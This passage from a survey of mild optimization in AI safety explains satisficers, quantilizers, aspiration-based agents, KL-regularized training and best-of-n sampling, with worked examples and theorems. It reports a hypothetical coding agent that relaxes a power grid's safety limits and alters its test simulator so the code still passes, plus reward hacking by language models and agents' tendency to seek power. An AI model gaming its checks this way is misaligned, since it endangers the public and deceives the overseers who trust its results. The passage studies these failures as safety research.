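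The discussion also exposed an ambiguity in the word "enough". Suppose a gamble offers a one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips and otherwise nothing. Its expected yield is 10 paperclips, so an agent that needs an expected 9 can accept it. An agent that stops counting at 9 paperclips would value the gamble at nine millionths of a paperclip and reject it. Capping the outcome therefore looks more sensible than capping the expected yield. But an agent that maximizes a capped count is still a maximizer with a bounded utility function, so Bostrom's argument about certainty applies to it too.

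In a 2017 post, Armstrong looks for an agent that would not become a maximizer and describes one that keeps its expected utility within a range, where too much is as unacceptable as too little. In his example, three actions yield 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants an average between 4 and 6. One action is removed at random, and the agent picks from the other two. An agent that takes 5 whenever it can will average 6.67 if it otherwise takes 10, which is too high, and 3.33 if it otherwise takes 0, which is too low. Without randomizing, the agent can hit the range only with circular choices, such as 5 over 0, 10 over 5 and 0 over 10. Bateson suspected that mammals have circular preferences like these. In Armstrong's example, they arise simply because the agent wants a moderate average.

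The range rules out pure maximization, but the agent can still mix maximization with useless actions. If it wants a success rate of about 90 percent, it can run the most extreme plan nine times in ten and do something useless the tenth time. Armstrong conceded in the comments that this is no real improvement on a satisficer. An agent that wants its confidence in some claim to stay between 40 and 60 percent also has a reason to avoid information that would settle the matter, such as a video. A companion post, *not all non maximisers become maximisers*, says that a similar design, the doubly bounded satisficer, has no direct use and mainly illustrates how oddly such agents can behave.

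### Satisficers and the pursuit of power

Even a satisficer that never rewrites itself may tend to gather power, in the sense of keeping many outcomes within reach. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a result of this kind for a wide range of decision rules by counting utility functions.

A decision rule may favour a small set of outcomes *A* under some utility functions and a larger set *B* under others. The rule is retargetable *n* times over if, for each function that makes it favour *A*, there are *n* ways to swap the utilities among the outcomes so that it favours *B*, and different swaps never produce the same function. For such a rule, the theorem states that, among all the rearrangements of any utility function, at least *n* times as many make the rule favour *B* as make it favour *A*.

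Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can run into a ghost and die, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. A maximizer dies only when death is worth 10, which happens in two of the six. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 finds two outcomes acceptable in every case. If it picks between them at random, it always survives when death is worth 0 and otherwise has an even chance of dying. The table adds a satisficer that considers death first and takes the first acceptable outcome.

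| Decision rule | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 4 of 6 | 0 | 2 of 6 |
| Satisficer choosing at random | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 |
| Satisficer considering death first | 2 of 6 | 0 | 4 of 6 |

The theorem covers satisficers that choose with equal probability among all options above the threshold. It does not cover a satisficer that searches in a fixed order, like the canteen program that serves the first acceptable menu. Such an agent might seek or avoid power, depending on the order.

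Similarly, Turner and Tadepalli prove their result only for quantilizers whose base distribution gives every available option the same probability. In Taylor's proposal, the base distribution usually comes from human behaviour, which makes some options far more common than others, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

The result also holds for a rule that picks outcomes entirely at random and for one that seeks the lowest utility. Averaged over the six assignments, the maximizer, the randomly choosing satisficer and a player who picks entirely at random all die a third of the time. So the theorem reflects how many outcomes lie on each side but doesn't measure how hard an agent will work to reach them. It also counts every rearrangement of the utilities equally, although designers don't pick goals at random.

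The learning algorithm's ability also matters. In another game, Montezuma's Revenge, an early algorithm called DQN never found its way out of the first room, so no choice of reward could direct it to anything beyond. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, because a useful method can teach an agent many different tasks. If so, the tendency would grow with capability, and choosing at random among options above a threshold would not remove it.

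### Aiming at an expected value

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has tried to turn the idea of a moderate average into a workable design. Its agents have an aspiration, a value that the expected result should equal. Suppose an agent has options worth 4 and 10 and an aspiration of 6. If it chooses the better option with probability *p*, it needs

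10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 6

which gives *p* = 1/3.

For longer tasks, the agent first works out the highest and lowest expected totals it could reach from each situation. If its aspiration lies between them, it can randomize, in the right proportion, between an action that would fall short and one that would overshoot. It then adjusts the aspiration for the next step. Heitzig's group proved that the expected total exactly equals the initial aspiration, provided that this aspiration was feasible and the agent's world model is accurate.

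A satisficer with a threshold of 6 could still choose the option worth 10 every time, but an agent with an aspiration of 6 could not. Typically only one plan maximizes a score, while many plans meet an aspiration, so designers can use other criteria to choose a safe one. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem would not automatically apply to such a choice, because the choice depends on more than expected utility.

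But an agent can meet an average target through extreme outcomes. Heitzig's group gives the example of an agent that must restore the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could meet this aspiration by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set to produce the right average. The group therefore has its agents look for less extreme actions, which proved surprisingly difficult. In one example, an agent has a week to collect fourteen apples and can pick at most six a day. One rule, which kept the agent's aspirations away from the extremes, made it pick six apples on each of the first two days. Another, which kept each day's harvest moderate, made it pick nothing for four days, two apples on the fifth and six on each of the last two. Both rules failed because they had the agent look only one step ahead.

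A homeostatic agent with a target of 6 would always choose the option worth 4 over a mixture of the options worth 4 and 10. The option worth 4 has a squared error of 4 and the option worth 10 has one of 16, so mixing them to average 6, as the aspiration requires, gives an average squared error of 8. Squared error penalizes variance, which is also why the agent keeps checking its paperclips. An aspiration on the average alone removes that reason to keep checking, but it leaves the agent indifferent between a steady 6 and a widely varying mixture with the same mean.

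Heitzig's group notes that an agent might cause others to maximize, but leaves this problem of delegation outside the project's scope. The approach also assumes that programmers write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from the agent's learned model of the world. This excludes systems like today's language models, in which a single large neural network develops its way of choosing through training.

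### A capable agent with the wrong objective

A goal that can be satisfied still has to be the right goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that knows its environment well but has an imperfect objective. The objective is fixed in advance and scores only outcomes, not how the agent achieves them.

One example is a coding agent that runs the software of an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent relaxes the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent could hardly have caused that risk, since nobody would have accepted its changes to the code.

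Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two agents. The first acts without any knowledge of the world or of people's wishes, and is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. The second knows the world and pursues an arbitrary objective with great skill, and it does far worse. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between the two agents' results.

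Their main theorem gives a lower bound on how much information about people's true preferences a safe objective must contain:

information in bits ≥ (1/*p*) × KL(*s* ‖ *b*)

Here *s* is the safety threshold, and *b* is slightly above the average value of skilfully pursuing an arbitrary objective. KL(*s* ‖ *b*) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities *s* and *b*. *p* is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. When *p* is small, most good outcomes turn out to be unreachable, so the objective has to specify a great many alternatives.

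Suppose *s* is 0.5, *b* is 0.001 and *p* is one in a million. The divergence is about 4 bits, so the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easily manageable. The bound becomes impractical only with more extreme numbers. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to describe and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem is exact, but whether it implies catastrophe depends on rough estimates like these.

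It also assumes that the agent can infer nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. In the canteen, an agent that learned that custard every day is bad for children would learn nothing about chips every day. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. They argue that the agent could still need an enormous amount of information, though people's preferences surely have more structure than that.

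The theorem's definition of an objective is broad enough to include homeostatic ones. A score based on distances from targets is still a fixed function of outcomes, so the theorem applies to an agent that maximizes it skilfully if the other assumptions hold. Making the goal satisfiable does not add information about what the targets leave out.

Limiting how hard an agent optimizes can help even when its objective is poor. Marklund and colleagues prove a result to this effect, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their agent starts from a base of harmless policies, the ones that look best before anyone knows anything about the environment. It maximizes its expected proxy reward times a factor λ, minus its KL divergence from that base, so λ sets the optimization pressure. However few bits of information designers can convey, some objective within that limit and some positive λ give better results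 than the base alone. The result otherwise requires only a finite number of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the base policies differ in true value.

This comes closer than anything in Bateson to showing that there can be a best amount of optimization pressure. With no pressure, the agent gains nothing over the base, and with too much it may cause a catastrophe. But the theorem shows only that a suitable objective and pressure exist, not how to find them, and the improvement could be tiny. It also requires harmless policies to start from, which neither a threshold nor a target range provides.

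## Theory: sampling from the better actions

A quantilizer starts with a set of mostly harmless policies, as Goldilocks' Law requires. It uses its score only to choose among actions that people already take, so a flaw in the score can make it favour a bad one but cannot lead it to an action that nobody takes.

### How a quantilizer chooses

Suppose the cooks in the school canteen write only four menus, and the score is the percentage of the food that the children eat. With *q* set to one tenth, the program's choice looks like this:

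| Menu | Base probability | Expected score | Share of the top tenth | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish pie | 0.05 | 92 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Pasta | 0.10 | 88 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Stew | 0.35 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Boiled cabbage | 0.50 | 55 | 0 | 0 |

The program works down from the highest score, adding up base probabilities until they reach *q*. Fish pie contributes 0.05, and pasta contributes the other 0.05, half of its base probability. The program then divides these shares by *q* so that they sum to one, and draws a menu at random with the resulting probabilities. The cutoff is a score of 88. In Turner and Tadepalli's formal definition, the cutoff is the lowest score that a draw from the base exceeds with probability at most *q*.

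At *q* = 1, the program imitates the cooks. As *q* approaches zero, it settles on the highest-scoring menu they ever write.

### The bound on cost

Write *P*(*a*) for the base probability of an action and *Q*(*a*) for the quantilizer's probability of choosing it. An action that lies wholly inside the top fraction gets exactly *P*(*a*)/*q*. The action at the cutoff gets at most that much, since only part of it may fit, and every other action gets zero. So for every action

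*Q*(*a*) ≤ *P*(*a*)/*q*

Now let each action have some cost *c*(*a*) that the score leaves out, and suppose that no cost is negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost under *Q* ≤ (expected cost under *P*)/*q*

According to MIRI's account of Taylor's paper, a 0.1-quantilizer causes on average at most 10 times as much harm as sampling from its base distribution would, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much.

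The proof doesn't use the score, so the bound holds however badly the score ranks the actions. It also holds without anyone knowing which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple.

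The school can also use the bound to set *q*. If it believes that its score overrates the cooks' menus by 1 point on average, and it can tolerate an average overestimate of 20 points, it can set *q* as low as 1/20.

### The sense in which it is optimal

Taylor also proved that no other rule achieves higher expected utility for the same worst-case expected harm. For any rule, let *t* be the largest factor by which it multiplies an action's base probability. If all the hidden harm lies in the action with that factor, the rule's expected harm is *t* times that of the base distribution. The worst case therefore depends only on *t*.

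For a given *t*, the rule with the highest expected score gives the best action as much probability as *t* allows, then does the same for the second best, and continues until the probabilities sum to one. This rule is a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*t*. Any rule with a higher expected score must raise some action's probability by more than a factor of *t*, and so has a worse worst case.

A maximizer does very badly by this standard. If it always serves a menu that the cooks write once in 10,000 times, *t* is 10,000, and if the cooks never write it, the possible harm has no limit. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that some compromises share this fault. A program that subtracts a penalty for unusual menus from the score, then serves the menu with the highest result, would still put all its probability on one menu, which might be one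 the cooks very rarely write.

The bound covers the worst case, in which the cost lies where it does the most damage. Real costs may be distributed less harmfully, and then the bound is little help in choosing *q*.

### An example with known quality

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. A language model can give one of three answers to a question. The proxy score is 60 percent true quality and 40 percent an irrelevant feature that the human raters happened to reward in the training data.

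| Answer | Base probability | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Hack | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

The hack is the worst answer but has the highest score, because it is full of the irrelevant feature. Gans built the example to study KL-regularized training, but the same numbers work for a quantilizer. At *q* = 0.5, the top half consists of the hack's 0.02 and 0.48 of the good answer's 0.49. The mean quality is then (0.02 × 0.4 + 0.48 × 0.9)/0.5, or 0.88. Other values of *q* give these results:

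| *q* | Mean proxy score | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 0.621 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.624 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0.640 | 0.40 |

Between *q* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.51, the mean quality is 0.9 − 0.01/*q*. It peaks at *q* = 0.51, where the quantilizer has dropped the mediocre answer and gives the good one almost every time. Below about *q* = 0.064, the quantilizer does worse than the base model alone.

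Optimization pressure therefore has an optimum here, as calcium does in a diet. But finding it requires knowing the true quality of each answer, and anyone who knew that could simply pick the good answer. The proxy score rises all the way down the table, so it doesn't show where true quality starts to fall. If the rare answer had a quality of 1 instead of 0.4 and everything else stayed the same, the best *q* would be 0.02. A rule based only on base probabilities and scores cannot distinguish these two cases.

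Testing the score on ordinary answers wouldn't help much either. Score and quality have a correlation of almost 0.9 under the base distribution, and someone who checked thirty random answers would have a better than even chance of never seeing the hack.

The cost bound holds but is very loose. If cost is the shortfall from a quality of 0.9, the base model's expected cost is 0.157. At *q* = 0.1 the bound is 1.57, more than three times the worst answer's cost, while the actual cost is 0.1.

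*Embedded Agency* calls this kind of failure extremal, because strong selection leads into a region where the score is no longer linked to the goal. It also describes a milder kind. A coach who picks basketball players by height will get a team that plays less well than its height suggests, because height is only roughly related to skill. A quantilizer limits the probability of extremal failure but still suffers from the milder kind, so the top tenth of ordinary menus will usually be somewhat less good than their scores suggest.

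### Faults in the base distribution

The bound scales with the risk already in the base distribution. Suppose one in a million of the trading strategies that people use would crash the stock market. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 might choose such a strategy as often as once in a thousand times. It could well come close to that limit, because reckless strategies often have high expected profits and would be common in the top fraction. A tenfold or hundredfold increase in risk is tolerable for school lunches but not for an electricity grid, unless the people who run the grid are extraordinarily careful. According to MIRI, Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

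The result also depends on how one counts actions. *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, says that they choose from many mild actions and very few extreme ones. That is true only if the base distribution gives extreme actions little weight. Suppose the canteen program generates 1,000 menus, of which 900 are chips and custard with different garnishes, and treats them all as equally likely. The top tenth will then consist entirely of chips and custard. Weighting menus by how often cooks write them avoids this, because having more garnishes to choose from doesn't make cooks more likely to serve custard every day.

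A designer could get such weights by training a model to imitate people, but a very accurate imitator leaves a quantilizer little room to improve on what people do. If the model assigns 99 percent probability to the cook making stew and 1 percent to fish pie, a 0.1-quantilizer still picks stew nine times in ten, even if fish pie scores higher. An inaccurate imitator leaves more room, but some of the extra options are the model's own mistakes, such as menus that no cook would write. If the score favours those mistakes, the quantilizer will pick them more often.

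*Embedded Agency* also asks where trusted distributions would come from, and how anyone would estimate the average error or choose an acceptable risk. It warns that adjusting *q* seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly all at once. In Gans's example, a developer who watched only the proxy score would have kept adjusting *q* in the same direction.

### Repeated choices

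The bound applies to a single draw. If an agent quantilizes at every step of a task, the factors can multiply. With *q* = 0.1, each of three steps can make an action 10 times as likely, so a particular sequence of three actions can become 1,000 times as likely.

Suppose the children love a liver pâté that is harmless on any one day but makes them ill if they eat it three days running. The cooks serve it on one day in a hundred, choosing independently each day, so the chance that they serve it on three given consecutive days is one in a million. A quantilizer may serve it on one day in ten, which raises that chance to one in a thousand.

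If the harm simply added up from day to day, the problem would not arise, because each day's expected harm would grow at most tenfold and so would the total. The factors multiply only when the harm depends on the combination of days, as it does with many poisons that build up in the body.

One remedy is to quantilize whole plans. The program would rank the cooks' possible three-day plans, keep the top tenth and draw one, so that no plan becomes more than 10 times as likely as before. But this makes the program less useful, because a single tenfold limit now covers all the days in a plan. Suppose the cooks' menus have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. Quantilizing each day at *q* = 0.1 raises the average to 0.95. Quantilizing three-day plans gives about 0.79 per day, and quantilizing hundred-day plans gives about 0.55.

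The forum index *Mild optimization* lists a 2018 post in which Vanessa Kosoy proposed a compromise. The agent moves among a finite number of states, and the hidden cost depends on the state. The agent maximizes its reward minus a penalty that depends on the largest factor by which it increases the time spent in any state, compared with a reference policy. This takes a manageable amount of computation, and it works for the pâté if the state includes what the children ate on the last two days. A designer who doesn't realize that the pâté builds up would have no reason to include that information.

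### Hidden benefits

The cost bound also assumes that the score never leaves out anything good. Carey shows that the bound can fail without this assumption. Suppose that 99 in 100 of the cooks' menus do unnoticed good worth 1 point, and the remaining one does unnoticed harm worth 99 points. The hidden effects average out to zero, so the cooks appear to do no harm overall. But if the harmful menu has the highest score, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will serve it every day and lose 99 points each time.

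Carey extends Taylor's guarantee to cover such cases. Let *k* be the largest average hidden loss that the base could have, and let *B* be the largest hidden benefit that any action could have. Then

true value ≥ expected score − *k*/*q* − *B*(1 − *q*)/*q*

where both the true value and the score are averages over the quantilizer's choices. In the example, *k* is 0, *B* is 1 and *q* is 0.01, so the last term is exactly 99. When *B* is zero, the formula reduces to Taylor's.

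If hidden benefits have no limit, this guarantee disappears. Enormous benefits from the menus that the quantilizer discards could have concealed equally enormous harm from the ones it keeps. Carey proves that only pure imitation then has any guarantee. If hidden harm has a limit but hidden benefits do not, either imitation or outright maximization has the best guarantee, because a quantilizer could suffer the full hidden harm on everything it chooses, as a maximizer could, while scoring lower.

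For a narrow task, it may be reasonable to assume that ordinary actions do little good that the score fails to count. But a lot of what people do prevents harm that nobody records. A cook who throws out doubtful fish keeps children from falling ill, but the score doesn't count this. If throwing it out makes lunch a little later or smaller, the menus of careful cooks will be underrepresented in the top tenth.

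### Building a successor

MIRI notes that a quantilizer will seldom delegate to a maximizer if people seldom do. If people would build such a maximizer once in a billion decisions, the bound implies that a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would do so at most once in ten million.

*Embedded Agency* is less optimistic. It argues that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both points can be true, since the base distribution makes a drastic change unlikely even though nothing in the agent's goal counts against it. The protection is also weaker in some jobs than in others. Programmers routinely start automated searches and set AI agents to work, so a quantilizer that imitates programmers will often do the same, and it will tend to choose those actions that raise its score most.

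### Quantilization as a limit on bits

The fraction *q* can also be expressed as bits of selection pressure. Each halving of the set of acceptable actions adds one bit, so a quantilizer applies log₂(1/*q*) bits. That is about 3.3 bits when *q* is 0.1 and about 20 bits when *q* is one in a million. In Gans's example, the best amount of pressure is just under one bit, and more than about four bits is worse than none.

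Some critics argue that a quantilizer is nothing new because it performs about as well as a maximizer whose strategy has to fit into log₂(1/*q*) bits, give or take a constant. In a long list of random strategies drawn from the base, we need to look through roughly 1/*q* of them to find one in the top fraction *q*, and it takes about log₂(1/*q*) bits to specify which one it is. A maximizer that may output that many bits can therefore do as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, if any strategy that takes *n* bits to describe turns up about once in 2ⁿ random strategies, a quantilizer with *q* slightly below 1/2ⁿ will do at least as well as a maximizer limited to *n* bits. Restricting an AI's output is an old idea that safety researchers have not found satisfactory, so the critics consider quantilization a failure too.

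The second half of the argument requires a base distribution in which short descriptions are common, such as one made of random computer programs. A twenty-bit program that seizes control of a computer network may be one random program in a million, but that frequency doesn't carry over to a base distribution of human behaviour, such as the actions of cooks, because people don't type programs at random.

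If a coffee-making robot has random motor commands as its base, almost every action is useless twitching, and *q* would have to be so small before the robot made any coffee that it would be under great optimization pressure. If the base is instead people steering the robot by joystick, who succeed half the time, a quantilizer that imitates them with *q* = 0.25 will make coffee reliably. It is equivalent to a maximizer that supplies two bits, but it can only use them to choose among four or so human attempts. The equivalence is a good measure of how much an agent selects, but a poor guide to whether the selection is dangerous.

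### Later proposals

Several proposals try to choose *q* on better grounds, or to replace the sharp cutoff. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which applies quantilization to agents that receive false rewards, leaves open how an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns. In 2023 Jeremy Gillen, whose post also appears in *Mild optimization*, suggested setting how hard the agent optimizes by how well the score predicts true value on fresh examples of ordinary behaviour, so that a more accurate score allows harder optimization. The resulting rule is often a quantilizer, but it sometimes also cuts off the very top of the ranking, where the estimates are noisiest. In Gans's example, cutting off the hack would raise the mean quality to 0.9, if the agent could tell that the hack's score was unreliable.

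A team at a 2023 research camp asked whether there is any reason to optimize softly. Its *AISC team report* concludes that an agent with ideal beliefs about what people value should maximize expected value. Such an agent would know that a score of 0.64 tends to come from a hack, and would choose the good answer. But real agents have to estimate those beliefs, so the corrected score is also a proxy, and maximizing it can go wrong in the same way. The team simulated safe actions, whose scores were informative, and unsafe actions, whose scores were not. When the agent's beliefs were only an estimate, the unsafe actions misled it again. On this view, the case for quantilization depends on how wrong we expect an agent's beliefs to be, which is hard to judge in advance.

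The same team observed that ordinary training already falls slightly short of full optimization. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, adjusts a model using random samples of data. With a constant step size, it keeps moving around the minimum of the training error and never settles there. But this randomness isn't tied to a trusted range of behaviour, so it provides no comparable bound on cost.

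A simpler method, best-of-*N* sampling, draws *N* answers from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. An answer must be drawn to be returned, so the method makes it at most *N* times as likely as it is under the base model. The cost bound therefore holds with *N* in place of 1/*q*. In Gans's example, mean quality peaks at 0.84 with four draws and falls to 0.47 with a hundred. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps the same sampling but subtracts a penalty from each score, small for typical answers and large for atypical ones. A penalty of slightly more than 0.02 on the hack would put the good answer first, and more draws would then do no harm. The penalty would also lower the score of an answer that was atypical because it was brilliant.

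Another variant accepts every action whose score is within, say, 5 percent of the best, but it loses the guarantee. If the hack scored 0.9 instead of 0.64, it would be the only answer within 5 percent of the best, and the agent would choose it every time, although the base model gives it only one time in fifty.

Forethought, a research organization, has proposed risk-averse AIs and regards quantilizers as similar in spirit. Its design changes the agent's goal so that each further gain is worth less, whereas a quantilizer keeps its goal and changes how it selects actions.

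### Comparison with an evolved range

A base distribution, like the range of conditions in which a species has evolved, records what has happened before without ending in disaster. Suppose the cooks' lunches contain between 200 and 600 milligrams of calcium, and a badly designed score rewards every extra milligram. A maximizer would add large amounts of calcium powder. A quantilizer would not exceed 600 milligrams, because no cook has, even if it had no information about what too much calcium does to a child. The simulated rice farmers in Lansing's model were similarly protected because they copied only schedules that a neighbour had already tried.

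The quantilizer's bound relies on trust in the base distribution, whatever the reason for that trust. It would still hold if more calcium were always better, although the quantilizer would then miss out on some benefit. Quantilization is therefore not an application of Bateson's principle, despite the resemblance.

Human records are also weaker evidence that an action is safe than an evolved range is. An animal that poisons itself leaves fewer descendants, but a cook who buys fish from an overfished sea keeps cooking, and the purchase enters the base distribution as normal behaviour.

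Limiting the probability of actions also doesn't limit any quantity in the world. If the cooks' lunches are spread evenly over their range, they give the children 400 milligrams of calcium on average, while a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 gives them about 580 every day. A cook might have written any one of these lunches, but no cook has ever kept up that dose for a year. An organism with too much calcium in its blood can excrete some of it, whereas the quantilizer corrects the excess only if the cooks it imitates would have noticed and changed the menu. If ten thousand schools run the same program and it favours the same fish pie in all of them, they may empty a fishery, even though each menu would look familiar to any cook.

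## Theory: staying close to a base model

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single action can become. Developers of language models usually set a looser limit on the average drift from a base model by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward.

### The objective and its solution

Let *P*(*y*) be the probability that the base model gives the answer *y*, π(*y*) the probability that the trained model gives it, and *r*(*y*) its reward. KL-regularized optimization looks for the π that maximizes

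expected reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ *P*)

Here KL(π ‖ *P*) is the average of log(π(*y*)/*P*(*y*)) over the trained model's answers. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The number β is the penalty per nat, so a change that adds one nat of divergence improves the objective only if it raises the expected reward by more than β.

The best policy has a simple form:

π\*(*y*) = *P*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

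where *Z* is the sum of *P*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is best, solve the formula for the reward, which gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/*P*(*y*)) + β log *Z*. Putting this into the objective gives, for any policy π,

objective = β log *Z* − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*.

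If one answer's reward is higher than another's by β, training multiplies its odds against the other by *e*, about 2.7. A difference of 10β multiplies them by about 22,000. Gans compares β to the scale parameter in economists' logit models, which sets how sharply people's choices respond to payoffs. A large β keeps the trained model close to its base. As β approaches zero, the model concentrates on the highest-scoring answer that the base can produce at all. The agent in Goldilocks' Law follows the same formula, with λ equal to 1/β.

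Training with this penalty is still maximization, but of the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the base model. An error in the reward distorts that quantity too, so if the reward overrates an answer by enough, training will favor that answer despite the penalty.

### The three-answer example again

In Gans's example, a rare hack scores slightly higher than a good answer but is much worse. The formula gives these results:

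| β | Good | Mediocre | Hack | Mean score | Mean true quality | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.892 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.613 | 0.857 | 0.47 |
| 0.03 | 0.918 | 0.009 | 0.073 | 0.620 | 0.861 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 0.310 | 0.000 | 0.690 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |

Quality peaks at about 0.862 when β is near 0.035, and drops below the base model's when β is under about 0.008. The best quantilizer does a little better, at 0.88, because it raises the probabilities of the good answer and the hack by the same factor, while the KL-regularized model always raises the hack's by more. The hack scores only 0.02 higher than the good answer, but this multiplies the ratio of the hack's probability to the good answer's by 1.5 at β = 0.05 and by 55 at β = 0.005.

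*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that explains why quality starts to fall. The change in mean quality equals the covariance, under the base model, between quality and the factor exp(*r*/β)/*Z*. When β is large, the factor rises almost linearly with the score, and in the base model higher scores mostly go with higher quality. When β is 0.005, the factor is about 35 for the hack and 0.6 for the good answer, so the hack determines the covariance.

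Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show that, under mild assumptions, averaging *n* reward models reduces the damage from their errors in proportion to 1/√*n*. Averaging cancels errors that vary from one model to the next. It wouldn't help in Gans's example, where the raters rewarded an irrelevant feature, so every model trained on their ratings would learn to reward it too.

### What a limit on average drift allows

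Suppose a base model takes some disastrous action once in a billion times. Another policy takes it 5 percent of the time and otherwise behaves like the base. Its KL divergence is

0.05 × log(0.05/10⁻⁹) + 0.95 × log(0.95) ≈ 0.84 nats

which is less than the divergence at β = 0.01 in the table. The action has become 50 million times as likely, but the logarithm of that factor is only 17.7, and it counts for just 5 percent of the average.

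A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction *q* of actions makes each of them 1/*q* times as likely as the base model does, so its KL divergence from the base model is log(1/*q*). At 0.84 nats, *q* is about 0.43, and the quantilizer takes the disastrous action at most 2.3 times in a billion. If the disaster costs a billion dollars, the expected loss per decision is 1 dollar for the base model, at most 2.31 dollars for the quantilizer and 50 million dollars for the other policy.

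KL-regularized training would produce that policy only if the disastrous action earned a higher reward. If all the other actions earn the same reward, the disastrous one reaches a probability of 5 percent only when its reward is 17.8β higher. A flawed score can create such a gap, and a gap of 21β is enough to make the disastrous action more likely than not.

According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which analyses training on automatically checked answers, a KL limit ensures that hacking is rare when both the limit and the base model's rate of hacking are small. If the limit is loose, hacking can become common even when the base model rarely does it. With a limit of 10 nats, a policy could take an action about half the time that the base model takes one time in a billion, and with 20.7 nats it could take that action every time.

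Best-of-*n* sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of *n* draws from the base model, limits both the average drift and the increase in any one answer. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove that its KL divergence is at most

log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Many earlier papers had treated this formula as exact. It is nearly exact when the base model spreads its probability thinly over many answers, but too high when different draws often give the same answer. If the base model has only two answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing without limit as the number of draws increases. In Gans's example with 100 draws, the formula gives 3.6 nats and the true value is 3.1.

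With five draws, the divergence is at most 0.81 nats, and the disastrous action comes up at most five times in a billion. This protection need not reduce reward much. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested best-of-*n* on safety and summarization, it came close to the highest expected reward possible at each KL divergence, while two common reinforcement learning algorithms fell well short. The main drawback of best-of-*n* is that the base model has to write *n* answers for every one the user sees.

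### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

The formula for the best policy works only if *Z* is finite, which depends on how often the base model produces extreme rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this by writing the reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true utility and *X* is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *x* eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, as it does for power laws. Normal distributions are light-tailed.

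They prove that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. They pick a threshold *t* and raise the probability of a reward above *t* to *c*/*t*. Since these rewards exceed *t*, they contribute at least *c* to the mean.

For example, suppose the chance of a reward above *x* is 1/*x*³ for *x* above 1, and *c* is 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the policy raises the chance of exceeding the threshold from one in a billion to 1 percent. The mean reward rises from 1.5 to about 16.5, and the KL divergence from the base model is 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, the mean is again about 16.5, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the chance of exceeding *x* were *e*⁻ˣ, which is light-tailed, the same change would raise the mean by about 10 and produce a divergence of almost 10 nats at either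 threshold.

If the true utility *V* is light-tailed, its mean returns to the base model's level as the KL divergence approaches zero. A policy can therefore get arbitrarily high reward while barely differing from its base and being no more useful. This result requires the reward to be heavy-tailed, but the error and the utility don't have to be independent. It applies to language models if the reward depends only on the finished text. A model with a maximum length can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards have an upper limit, but the theorem still matters in practice if rewards follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values.

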